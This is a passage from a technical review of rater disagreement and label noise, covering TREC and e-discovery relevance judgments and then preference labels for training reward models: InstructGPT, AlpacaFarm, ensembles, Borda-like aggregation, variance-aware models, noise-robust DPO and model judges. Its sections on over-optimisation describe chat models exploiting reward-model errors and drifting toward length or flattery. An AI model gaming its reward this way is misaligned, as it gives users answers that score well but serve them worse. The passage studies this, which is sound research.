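None of these changes was statistically significant, but the study could have missed a modest benefit because Webber had sized it to detect a difference in kappa of about 0.23. It also covered only one request and two assessors. Short statements of intent had helped assessors in the study by Kinney and others. The guidelines may not have helped here because the request was already fairly explicit.

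The students then reviewed both batches again together. Kappa between them rose to at least 0.95, but their agreement with the official judgments was only 0.67 to 0.69, no better than the second student had managed alone on the one-sentence request. Agreement between judges was again a poor guide to the quality of their labels. Webber suspected that one student had adopted the other's view.

Webber suggested that people may be unable to put their idea of relevance fully into writing, or that readers cannot keep so many instructions in mind. He thought an authority might convey relevance better by labelling examples for an algorithm than by writing instructions for another person. That would be a reason for the authority to label the training documents personally, despite the cost.

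### Mistakes or differences of opinion

In *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (2011), Maura Grossman, a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, argued that most disagreement in legal review has a simpler cause. They examined the 2009 Legal track, in which law students and contract lawyers judged 49,285 documents for seven mock requests. The participating teams appealed 2,976 of these judgments, and the topic authorities reversed 89% of those appealed.

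Grossman and Cormack re-read samples of the reversed judgments and asked whether a reasonable person could have defended either answer. They thought the authority was clearly right in nearly 90% of cases and clearly wrong in about 5%. They found only about 5% arguable, although they had expected mostly borderline cases. One reviewer had marked an email irrelevant to a request covering the shredding of documents, although its writer planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m. Another had marked a demand for $80 in fantasy football dues irrelevant to a request about fantasy football.

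Grossman and Cormack added a game to a later version, *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (2012), to show that people can disagree even when there is a right answer. Eleven people, most of them well-known lawyers or judges, were shown 25 drawings of the letter T and picked out those that were taller than they were wide. Some pairs of players agreed on as few as 12% of the letters, though every answer could have been checked with a ruler. The players' accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%.

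Other researchers see relevance itself as uncertain. *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012) contrasts Grossman and Cormack's explanation with that of Webber, Chandar and Carterette, who found that disagreement varied with a document's rank. Cormack and Grossman later listed criticisms of their related work on the 2009 data, including that the authorities did not rule blind and that the appeals process favoured the participating teams.

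The appeals are also an unusual sample. Grossman and Cormack pointed out that each stage of selection favoured controversial documents, which should have produced more borderline cases than a random sample. But teams have most reason to appeal when they expect to win, so appeals also favour obvious mistakes. Borderline judgments that no team appealed never reached the study. The authority was not always consistent either. Grossman had been the authority for the request about destroying evidence, and when she judged ten of its most doubtful documents again without seeing her earlier rulings, she reached the same ruling on only five.

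Other studies support both explanations. Kutlu and colleagues read the reasons that crowd workers gave for disagreeing with TREC's assessors and found that many of the workers' judgments were plausible and that in many cases the TREC assessor had made a mistake. In a laboratory study, *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification* (2016), Roegiest and Cormack showed assessors the same documents mixed with different sets of others. The assessors judged 54% of these documents relevant when the others were chosen at random or because the classifier was unsure about them, but only 42% when the others were the ones most likely to be relevant. Systems like Cormack and Grossman's mostly show users documents that are likely to be relevant, so this way of choosing training documents may make the labels stricter.

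Whether a wrong label recurs matters more for training than whether it is a mistake or an opinion. Mistakes can recur as regularly as opinions if reviewers misread the request. In the 2009 track, the authorities reversed only 2% of the reviewers' acceptances for the request about football, but 54% for one about energy schedules and bids. The energy request produced 882 wrong acceptances, a third of all the reversals in the track. Random slips would be unlikely to cluster like this. If a classifier had been trained on the reviewers' original labels for that request, most of its examples of relevant documents would have been wrong. Cormack and Grossman's method of re-judging documents where the classifier and the reviewer disagree could miss many such mistakes, because a classifier that had learned the misreading would give the same labels as the reviewer.

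## Training reward models on individual preference labels

In document review, a trainer's scattered mistakes did limited harm to a classifier, but the classifier learned any misreading the trainer repeated. Reward models have the same weakness, and they must also score many answers unlike any a rater has seen.

### Testing on raters left out of training

Much of the early evidence comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT. About 40 contractors, selected with a screening test, ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking gives a preference label for every pair of answers, which makes six labels for four answers and 36 for nine. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If each answer in a pair is equally likely to be preferred, that is a kappa of about 0.45, almost the same as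 the 0.44 between two TREC-4 assessors. A second group, hired from the same suppliers without the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

OpenAI's researchers tested whether InstructGPT's reward model had learned the tastes of particular raters. They divided the raters into five groups, trained a reward model on the labels of four and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the preferences of raters included in training and 69.6% of those of raters left out. The small drop suggests that the models had mostly learned what the raters had in common. A separate group of contractors, who had produced no training labels, also strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3.

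All five groups had passed the same screening and read the same instructions, so the test varied the raters and kept the standard fixed, much as Voorhees did with TREC-4. If each rater matched a shared consensus 84% of the time and otherwise erred at random, two raters would agree about 73% of the time, but a model that had learned the consensus would score 84%. Under that assumption, disagreement between raters doesn't fully explain a score of 72%.

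### Agreement in newer datasets

Raters in several newer datasets agree less. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two public collections of chat answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. *SocialArena* (2026) reports how often three raters chose the same one of four possible labels for a pair of answers. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) and *Reward Lightning* (2026) cover generated video, and both use Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

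| Dataset | Agreement on pairs |
|---|---|
| MultiPref, four raters | Weighted kappa 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2, three to five raters | Weighted kappa 0.39 |
| SocialArena, three raters | All three agree on 39% |
| SoliReward, five raters | Fleiss' kappa 0.35 |
| Reward Lightning | Fleiss' kappa 0.68 |

The figures aren't on the same scale. Weighted kappa, for instance, treats a disagreement between "slightly better" and "much better" as less serious than one about which answer is better. In SocialArena, two raters picked at random would agree on about 57% of pairs, which is a kappa of roughly 0.42 if the four labels are equally common.

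Reward Lightning's figure is the highest and needs the most caution. Reward Lightning trained its raters in repeated rounds until their agreement stopped changing, and discarded the work of anyone who failed hidden test questions. This may have removed carelessness, but it may also have taught the raters the same habits, as the two students in Webber's experiment may have learned from each other by conferring.

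Lian and colleagues also had their five raters judge single videos as pass or fail. The raters agreed more on these judgments (kappa 0.49) than on pairs (0.35). Relative judgments had worked better for Rees and Schultz, but the video raters were looking for specific faults, such as deformed bodies. It is also hard to choose between two videos made from one prompt because they are often about equally good. Relative judgments may be easier only when the items clearly differ.

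### Mistakes, tastes and missing opinions

Low agreement doesn't show how many labels are wrong. Zhang and colleagues read samples of pairs on which raters disagreed and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and formatting in 20% and 32%, respectively. Unclear prompts played a part in about a fifth in each dataset. For example, when a prompt asked the model to pretend to be a database server, one answer described the server's virtues and the other displayed a command line and waited for input. Errors in the answers, which raters may miss or weigh differently, played a part in only 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

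Two groups of raters can also differ consistently. MultiPref has labels from two crowd workers and two screened experts for each pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines the 2,885 pairs on which the two workers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs, even though requiring agreement within each group had already removed the hardest ones. The six chat models still ranked in the same order under both groups' labels.

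Jha calculates that this was partly luck. Switching groups typically changed the gap between two models' win rates by 2.6 percentage points. Two models ranked next to each other were only 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38% chance of changing places. With ten models spread over the same range, there would be an 86% chance of at least one pair changing places. Jha also argues that reward models would inherit the difference between the groups because they learn from single labels, but did not train any to test this.

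Some labels may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on opinion research showing that people will answer questions on which they have no stable view. When they removed the least self-consistent raters from an existing set of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, the majority's verdict reversed on 18.6% of prompts and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points. They conclude that the inconsistent raters' errors leaned in one direction. Checking for consistency can't catch every problem, because two raters can each be consistent while one takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and the other takes it to mean "comforting".

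When a dataset has only one label per item, developers can estimate label noise with software such as Cleanlab, which trains a classifier on part of the data, predicts the remaining labels, and flags those that differ from the classifier's confident predictions. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied Cleanlab to five public datasets.

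| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Models | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The last row doesn't show that half of SHP's labels are wrong, because a classifier that could hardly predict the labels would also flag about half of them. Pan and colleagues score answers one at a time, whereas HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers won, so a good answer that lost to a better one counts as bad. This may explain many of the flags. The low figures don't guarantee that the labels are right, because this check can miss errors that raters share, as in document review.

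### Over-optimisation in AlpacaFarm

Over-optimisation happens when training against a reward model keeps raising its scores while the real quality of the answers stalls or falls. This happens because every score contains some error, and choosing the highest-scoring answers favours those whose scores are too high.

In an invented example, a chat model writes 16 answers to a prompt. The answers' true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so choosing the best one would gain 1.77 points over the average. If the reward model's random errors also follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, choosing the highest-scoring answer gains 1.25 points. If the errors are twice as large, the gain drops to 0.79, even though the winning score rises from 2.5 to 3.9. With errors like these, choosing from more answers still improves quality, but more slowly. Quality falls if a few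 answers have enormous errors, or if errors grow as answers become stranger.

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) studied whether disagreement between raters contributes to this. They simulated the whole training process with language models as raters, and compared it with the same process run on labels from 16 crowd workers. The chat model was a small version of Meta's LLaMA. They measured its quality by how often raters preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci003.

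They tried two kinds of simulated rater. The first was a single GPT-4 prompt, which agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). The second was a pool of 13 raters made from different models and prompts. They reversed the pool's labels at random a quarter of the time. A fourth label from the same source contradicted the majority of the first three about 10% of the time for the GPT-4 rater, 43% for the varied pool and 35% for people.

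With human labels, the chat model's win rate rose at first and then fell as training went on. The same happened with labels from the varied pool, but not with labels from the GPT-4 rater. This over-optimisation was strongest when the pool had both the 13 raters and the random reversals, but it also seemed to appear with the reversals alone. Dubois and colleagues therefore suspect that variability in human labels is partly responsible for it.

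A weakness of the comparison is that, in the GPT-4 condition, the same GPT-4 rater supplied the training labels and evaluated the results. A chat model that had learned to exploit quirks in GPT-4's ratings would have kept scoring well. Over-optimisation also doesn't require noise. In the same year, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found over-optimisation using labels with no added noise, which came from a large reward model used in place of human raters.

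### The right order of methods, but a poor model

Dubois and colleagues also compared training methods. The table shows win rates against Davinci003 for four methods that use preference labels, and for the model all four started from. They ran each method twice, once with simulated raters for both training and evaluation and once with people for both.

| Method | Simulated raters | People |
|---|---|---|
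| PPO (reinforcement learning against the reward model) | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers by reward-model score | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Further training on answers with the best scores | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Starting model, no preference labels | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Further training on the answers that raters preferred | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns. The rank correlation was 0.98 across eleven systems, including some the researchers had not trained. Like a second set of TREC assessors, the noisy simulated raters gave lower scores but ranked the systems almost identically.

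The varied pool's noisy labels were good enough to choose a training method, but not to train a model that people preferred to the starting model. When people judged the best PPO model trained on these labels, its win rate was 43%, no better than the starting model's 44%. A PPO model trained on the more consistent GPT-4 labels reached 50%, and one trained on human labels reached 55%.

Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the human labels were also noisy and produced the best model. Those labels had an advantage because they came from the same pool of workers who judged the results, while the 13 simulated raters may have shared some preferences that people lack. The experiment changed both the amount of noise and whose preferences the labels reflected, so their effects can't be separated.

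### Reversing a quarter of the labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, isolated random noise more cleanly. They followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large reward model defines true quality. Their 7-billion-parameter model compared two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and they trained much smaller reward models on its choices, once with correct labels and once with 25% of them reversed at random. This is a lot of noise, because two raters who each reversed a quarter of their labels independently would agree only 62.5% of the time, near the bottom of the 60 to 75% range that Coste and colleagues cite for agreement between people.

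They then optimised a chat model against the small reward models and tracked its true quality. In some tests they chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, and in others they used PPO. As a remedy, they trained five reward models and combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for variance.

Suppose all five models give one answer a score of 2, while four of them give another answer 1 and the fifth gives it 7. The second answer has the higher mean, 2.2 to 2, but the first has the higher minimum, 2 to 1. If we subtract half the variance from each mean, the first answer still scores 2 and the second drops to −0.68.

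When choosing the best of many answers, combining reward models improved final quality by up to about 30% over using a single one when the labels were correct, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. With noisy labels, averaging the reward models' scores still led to over-optimisation, but the two cautious rules did not. With PPO, the cautious rules also needed a penalty for drifting from the starting model to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

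The larger gain with noisy labels suggests that much of the harm came from errors that differed between the five reward models. These models were trained on the same labels and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. If the raters had all favoured long answers, all five models would probably have learned to do so, and their scores would have differed little. The method protects against random labelling errors better than against errors that raters share, for the same reason that majority vote fails when crowd workers make the same mistake.

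### When noise does little harm

Moderately noisy labels are often still useful for training. In AlpacaFarm, an additional human label disagreed with the majority about a third of the time, yet training on human labels raised the chat model's win rate from 44% to 55%. InstructGPT's raters disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons, but people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Neither project could compare its results with training on error-free labels, which might have produced better models.

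*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that one kind of noise in raters' judgments doesn't change how a reward model ranks answers. Suppose each rater sees the average value of an answer plus a random deviation. If the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and small deviations can occur in either direction, a reward model with unlimited data will rank the answers by their average value, though the noise may shrink the gaps between their scores.

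Real datasets are finite, so some order is lost even under these conditions. The more serious problem is that the noise often differs between answers. For example, raters who overlook mistakes in fluent prose will overrate fluent answers but not clumsy ones.

### Longer answers

Answer length is a good test of whether training amplifies a preference that raters share. AlpacaFarm's raters, both human and simulated, tended to prefer longer answers. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters. Sampling 16 answers and choosing the one with the highest reward-model score raised the average to 570, and training the model with PPO instead raised it to 637. When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the starting model listed them in a sentence, while the PPO model explained each one.

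Explanations can be useful, so some of the extra length may have been an improvement. Length also affected comparisons between systems. People rated the small PPO model slightly above ChatGPT. The researchers found this surprising and attributed it to having asked ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. Simulated raters gave ChatGPT a win rate of 61% with that limit, and a slightly different set of simulated raters gave it 89% without it.

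Training can exaggerate a majority preference even when the reward model has measured it correctly. Suppose that, for answers with the same content, 60% of raters prefer the long version and 40% the short one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the long version then scores 0.41 points higher. A chat model that always chooses the highest-scoring answer will never write the short version that 40% of raters prefer. A penalty for drifting from the starting model reduces this effect substantially only if the penalty is large. In its standard form, training multiplies the odds of the long version by exp(0.41/β), where β is the penalty's weight. If β is 0.1 and the starting model wrote each version half the time, the trained model will write the long one 98% of the time.

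Zhang and colleagues found that raters frequently disagree about length. Their preferences cancel out only if the two sides are equally strong. If 60% of labels favor the longer response, collecting more labels would measure that share more precisely, but the trained model would still write the long version. The same would happen with a confident tone or flattery if raters consistently favored either by a small margin.

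Developers' instructions can also make labels lean consistently in one direction. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. If models replace people as raters, the labels take on the models' lean instead. Jha had three open models judge MultiPref pairs, and all three agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

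### How a reward model combines opposing groups

If raters belong to groups with different preferences, a single score per answer must be a compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of the vote against the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

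Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A gets 60% of the votes against each of the others, so its average is 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. C gets 40% against A and 0% against B, an average of 20%. B receives the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer A to B.

The reward model can't reproduce all three votes with one number per answer. If A's score is set to 0, the best fit gives B 0.31 and C −1.24.

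| Comparison | Raters' votes for the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted scores match each answer's total share of the votes but get all three comparisons wrong. A chat model trained on these scores would learn to give answer B.

B may be a sensible choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40% rank A last. But A would come first if the data left out C, which hardly anyone wants, or if raters compared A with B ten times as often as they compared the other pairs. The winner therefore depends partly on which alternatives the developers happen to collect, and collecting more labels in the same way won't change that.

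The rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the majority claimed to rank the answers A, C, B, then B's average would drop to 40%, and A would win with 60%.

Borda counts can fail to reflect how much an answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from richer families and are slightly annoyed to read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The information greatly helps the minority who qualify, but the chatbot learns to leave it out because preference labels record only which answer each person prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from any number of comparisons alone.

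### Keeping every rater's label

When several people label each pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice. A soft label instead records the split, such as 2/3 if two of three raters prefer A. Metrikov and others used similar probabilities for documents. Training on the three labels separately has the same effect, because their average loss equals the loss on the soft label.

*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 ways of training text classifiers on six datasets where people disagreed. Soft labels and separate labels did best in most cases, ahead of more complicated methods. The study did not test reward models, and it measured success mainly by how well a classifier reproduced the spread of human opinion.

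Zhang and colleagues found that training reward models on every rater's label has limited benefit, because the models still score pairs that divided the raters much like pairs on which they agreed. On MultiPref pairs where no rater opposed the majority, a reward model trained on majority labels gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for one trained on every label. Training on every label made all the predictions less confident, but the average probability was still 0.58 on pairs that most raters had called a tie.

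Raters can also say how much better an answer is. Developers have turned such grades into soft labels, for example 0.95 for "significantly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better", which correspond to gaps of 2.9 and 0.6 points between the two answers' reward scores. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that these numbers are arbitrary. Their method learns from the data how large a gap each grade represents, and it predicted held-out grades to within one level about 85% of the time. On standard tests of reward models, it matched or beat the methods with fixed numbers.

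SelectiveRM, a method from Pan and colleagues, compares each label with the reward model's predictions for similar answers, treats the fraction that fits worst as suspect, and discards it. To test the method, they reversed labels in the training data of three datasets and left the test labels unchanged. On HelpSteer, the average squared error was 0.083 with ordinary training and 0.063 with SelectiveRM. On PKU-SafeRLHF, ordinary training gave 0.089 and SelectiveRM 0.057.

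The chat models trained with these reward models improved less evenly. For one based on Qwen2.5-7B, a safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 on one test and from 0.217 to 0.268 on another. On the first test, the noise had apparently done little damage that filtering could repair. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when wrong labels follow a consistent pattern. If most raters overrate long answers, the labels that fit worst may be the few that don't overrate them.

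### Predicting how much raters differ

A variance-aware reward model gives each answer an average score m and a standard deviation s, which represents how much opinions of the answer vary. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If A leads by one point and both standard deviations are 0.5, about 92% of raters should prefer A. If both are 2, only 64% should. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can express the second case only by bringing the scores closer together, which makes a divisive answer look the same as a mediocre one.

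Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this approach on HH-RLHF. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of its pairs and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model's input doesn't include which instruction applied. The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. The table shows how often each model ranked the harmful answer higher, and how often its ranking matched raters' choices about helpfulness on ordinary prompts. The cautious versions rank answers by a score near the bottom of each answer's predicted range instead of by its average predicted score.

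| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, all labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, all labels | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Full range of scores, all labels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

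Predicting the variance didn't help by itself, since both new models scored the harmful answer higher more often than the ordinary model did. The gain came from avoiding answers that divided opinion, which also lowered agreement on helpfulness by about two points. Caution suited this test because a harmful answer was the main danger. In the Pell Grant example, caution might lead the chatbot to avoid the divisive advice that poorer students need.

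Zhang and colleagues trained similar reward models on labels from several raters. These models were better than ordinary reward models at distinguishing pairs of responses that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. Their AUROC was 0.16 higher, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains why the predicted variances can be hard to interpret. Doubling all of a model's average scores and standard deviations leaves every predicted preference the same, so preference labels can't show which version is right. The doubling doesn't affect a ranking based on a low point in each answer's range of scores, but it can change a ranking based on the average minus the variance, because the variance quadruples while the average only doubles.

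Fang and colleagues add two rough labels for each answer, which record whether it passes a low and a high standard of quality. Suppose the standards are set at 0 and 1, and half of people would rate an answer above 1. If 84% would rate it above 0, its average score is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If only 69% would, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. Fang and colleagues report that the extra labels improved both reward models and chat models on four datasets where raters disagreed. The labels came from existing reward models and language-model judges, so the new reward model can inherit any bias those have.

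## What the cases share and where comparing differs from training

One simple model accounts for most of these results. On a single topic, the score that a judge's decisions give a system is roughly

score = quality + strictness + leaning + error.

Quality is how well the system actually did. Strictness is how much this judge raises or lowers every system's score. Leaning is what the judge adds for systems of a particular kind, such as those that return pages repeating the query's words. Error is anything that does not recur, such as misreading a document. The approach comes from generalizability theory, a branch of test theory. *Test theory for evaluating reliability of IR test collections* uses that theory to estimate how the reliability of a search evaluation depends on the numbers of queries and assessors.

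### Subtracting two systems

If the same judge scores systems A and B on the same topic, then

measured gap = true gap + (leaning towards A − leaning towards B) + (error on A − error on B).

A judge's strictness cancels out when two systems are compared, but random errors remain. Suppose the difference between the errors in the two systems' scores has a standard deviation of 0.10 on one topic. Averaged over 50 topics, that difference has a standard deviation of 0.10/√50, or 0.014. Random error would then reverse a true gap of 0.04 (2.8 standard deviations) about 0.2% of the time and a gap of 0.01 (0.7 standard deviations) about 24% of the time. Adding topics would make both reversals less likely, but it would not reduce any bias the judges share.

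These invented numbers come close to Voorhees's result from 2000. If 33 systems, as in TREC-4, had true scores 0.01 apart, and two independent panels of judges made this much random error, the panels' rankings would differ on about 17 of the 528 pairs, a tau of 0.93. Voorhees found about 16 pairs and a tau of 0.938. The match proves little, because other spacings and error sizes could also produce it, but the example shows that reversals occur mostly between neighbouring systems. Neighbours make up 6% of the pairs and two thirds of the reversals, and the panels would disagree about the order of 36% of neighbouring pairs.

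The choice of topics usually causes more trouble than random judging error. Voorhees and Buckley, in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, used TREC results to estimate how often a comparison of two systems would come out differently on other topics. With 50 topics, the systems had to differ by 0.05 to 0.06 in mean average precision for 95% confidence that a different 50 would rank them in the same order. In the example above, random judging error would reverse a true gap of 0.05 in only about one of 5,000 comparisons.

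Assessors can still affect whether a difference between systems is statistically significant. In *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*, Webber and colleagues simulated second assessors for TREC-4 and retested each pair of systems. When they varied both assessors and topics, 8 to 14% of the pairs gained or lost significance.

### Leanings that cancel and leanings that do not

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a chat system's score depends on the judge. Five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a general test, and each model graded the answers of all five from 1 to 10. The table shows the average grades from two of the judges.

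| System | GPT-5.2 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.20 | 9.88 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 1.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 1.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.90 | 8.58 | 1.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.09 | 7.16 | 1.07 |

The difference between the judges' grades (last column) varies by model, so the judges differ in more than strictness. Gemini's grades are 1.44 points higher on average, which alone does not affect the order. But the difference is only 1.04 for GPT-5.2, enough to change the winner, so each judge ranks itself first. The difference is also small for Qwen, but it comes last by a wide margin under both judges.

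Zhu and colleagues attribute more than 94% of the variance in a system's MT-Bench score to the choice of judge. This figure overstates the problem for comparing systems because it includes differences in how strictly judges score, but the choice of judge still affected the rankings. With five judgments per question, all from one judge, the average tau with the whole panel's ranking was 0.66, and the top system differed from the panel's 51% of the time. Rotating the five judges took the same number of judgments and gave a tau of 0.96, with a different top system 20% of the time. On a test of simulated therapy sessions, where the systems' scores were further apart, a single judge gave a tau of 0.91.

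At TREC, different people judge different topics, which is also a form of rotation. Organisers give up that rotation when they have one language model judge every topic.

Rotating judges cannot remove a bias that the whole panel shares, and adding similar judges helps little. If the errors of K judges have correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the error only as much as averaging K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent judges would. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 reduce error as much as 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them can do better than two. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries of several votes from the same model. Predictions that assumed independent errors missed the juries' real accuracy by 8 or 9 percentage points, while predictions that allowed for the correlation missed it by less than one. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent.

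A judge's leaning also limits what extra judgments can achieve. Han and Kim tested samples of up to 100 comparisons for each of the 23 pairs of chat systems with a clear human preference. Claude Sonnet still failed to reproduce that preference reliably on 6 pairs, Claude Opus on 8 and GPT-6 Luna on 16. In some of these failures, the judge may have favored the two systems almost equally and needed more comparisons. Where the judge favors the system people liked less, more comparisons will only confirm that preference.

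### Random flips in preference labels

Preference labels, like comparisons of systems, cancel out a rater's strictness, because a rater who chooses between two answers to one prompt applies the same strictness to both. A yes/no label depends on how strict the rater is, which helps explain why Webber and Pickens (2013) found that training on another assessor's labels harmed classification more than ranking.

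Random errors in preference labels also have a predictable effect. Suppose raters would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, but reverse a fraction e of their labels at random. A then wins with probability

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e.

With e = 0.25, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.70. As long as e is below one half, the better answer still wins most of the votes, but by a smaller margin. In Bradley-Terry scores, A's lead falls from 2.20 points to 0.85. Larger leads shrink by a greater proportion. A lead of 4.60, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99, falls to 1.07.

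Because the leads shrink unevenly, no set of scores fits the noisy labels exactly. The order of the answers still stays the same if labels are unlimited and raters compare every pair equally often. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) showed that, under those conditions, a reward model ranks answers by their average share of the vote. Flipping labels at rate e turns an average share s into (1 − 2e)s + e, which preserves the order.

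The main drawback is that training needs more labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, estimate that if raters reverse a fraction e of the labels, their method needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as training on correct ones. That is 1.6 times as many if 10% are reversed, 4 times at 25% and 25 times at 40%.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

The method changes the loss for each label to

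corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss(label as given) − e × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2e).

Chowdhury and colleagues designed the corrected loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chat model on preference labels without a separate reward model, but it works for reward models too. Suppose a reward model scores A one point above B. The ordinary loss is 0.31 if the label favours A and 1.31 if it favours B. With an error rate of e = 0.25, the corrected losses are −0.19 and 1.81. If the correct label is A, a rater records A three times out of four, so the average corrected loss is 0.75 × (−0.19) + 0.25 × 1.81 = 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss with the correct label.

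The correction is right only on average. In this example, it makes each label push the scores harder, with a force of 0.77 instead of 0.27 if the label favours A and 1.23 instead of 0.73 if it favours B. Wrong labels push harder too, and it takes many labels for the pushes to balance out.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by training GPT-2 large, a small, older language model, to write positive film reviews. They reversed 40% of the labels at random and used a sentiment classifier as the measure of true quality.

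| Training labels and loss | DPO | Reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Noisy labels, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Noisy labels, soft labels | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Noisy labels, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

This is a favourable test, because the experimenters created the kind of noise the formula assumes and left out pairs of reviews that were close in quality. The correction requires a known flip rate that is the same for every pair. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by trying several values on held-out data, but they offer no remedy for a rate that varies. Real raters probably make more mistakes on some kinds of pair than on others.

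### Errors that follow a feature of the answer

Suppose raters reverse 10% of their labels when the better answer is longer and 40% when it is shorter. If the two cases are equally common, the average reversal rate is again 25%. A better answer that should win 90% of the votes now wins 82% when it is longer and 58% when it is shorter.

The majority is still right in both cases, so checking majority votes would not reveal a problem. But a reward model can fit these votes best by giving the better answer 0.92 points for quality and the longer answer a bonus of 0.60. It will then score a long answer above a better short one whenever the difference in quality is less than about two thirds of the difference in this example. Collecting more labels would make the estimate of the bonus more precise but would not remove it.

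The correction for random flips does not help here. Reversing the flip formula with the average rate of 25% gives (0.58 − 0.25)/0.5 = 66% for the better short answers and an impossible 114% for the better long answers.

Model judges can be sensitive to length as well. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a measure of bias towards answers with harmless padding fell from 0.547 for a small model to about 0.13 for stronger ones. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models' ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with the length of the answers, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Those ratings concerned verbosity, not quality, but they suggest that a panel of models could share a dependence on length that people do not have.

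### Choosing the best of many answers

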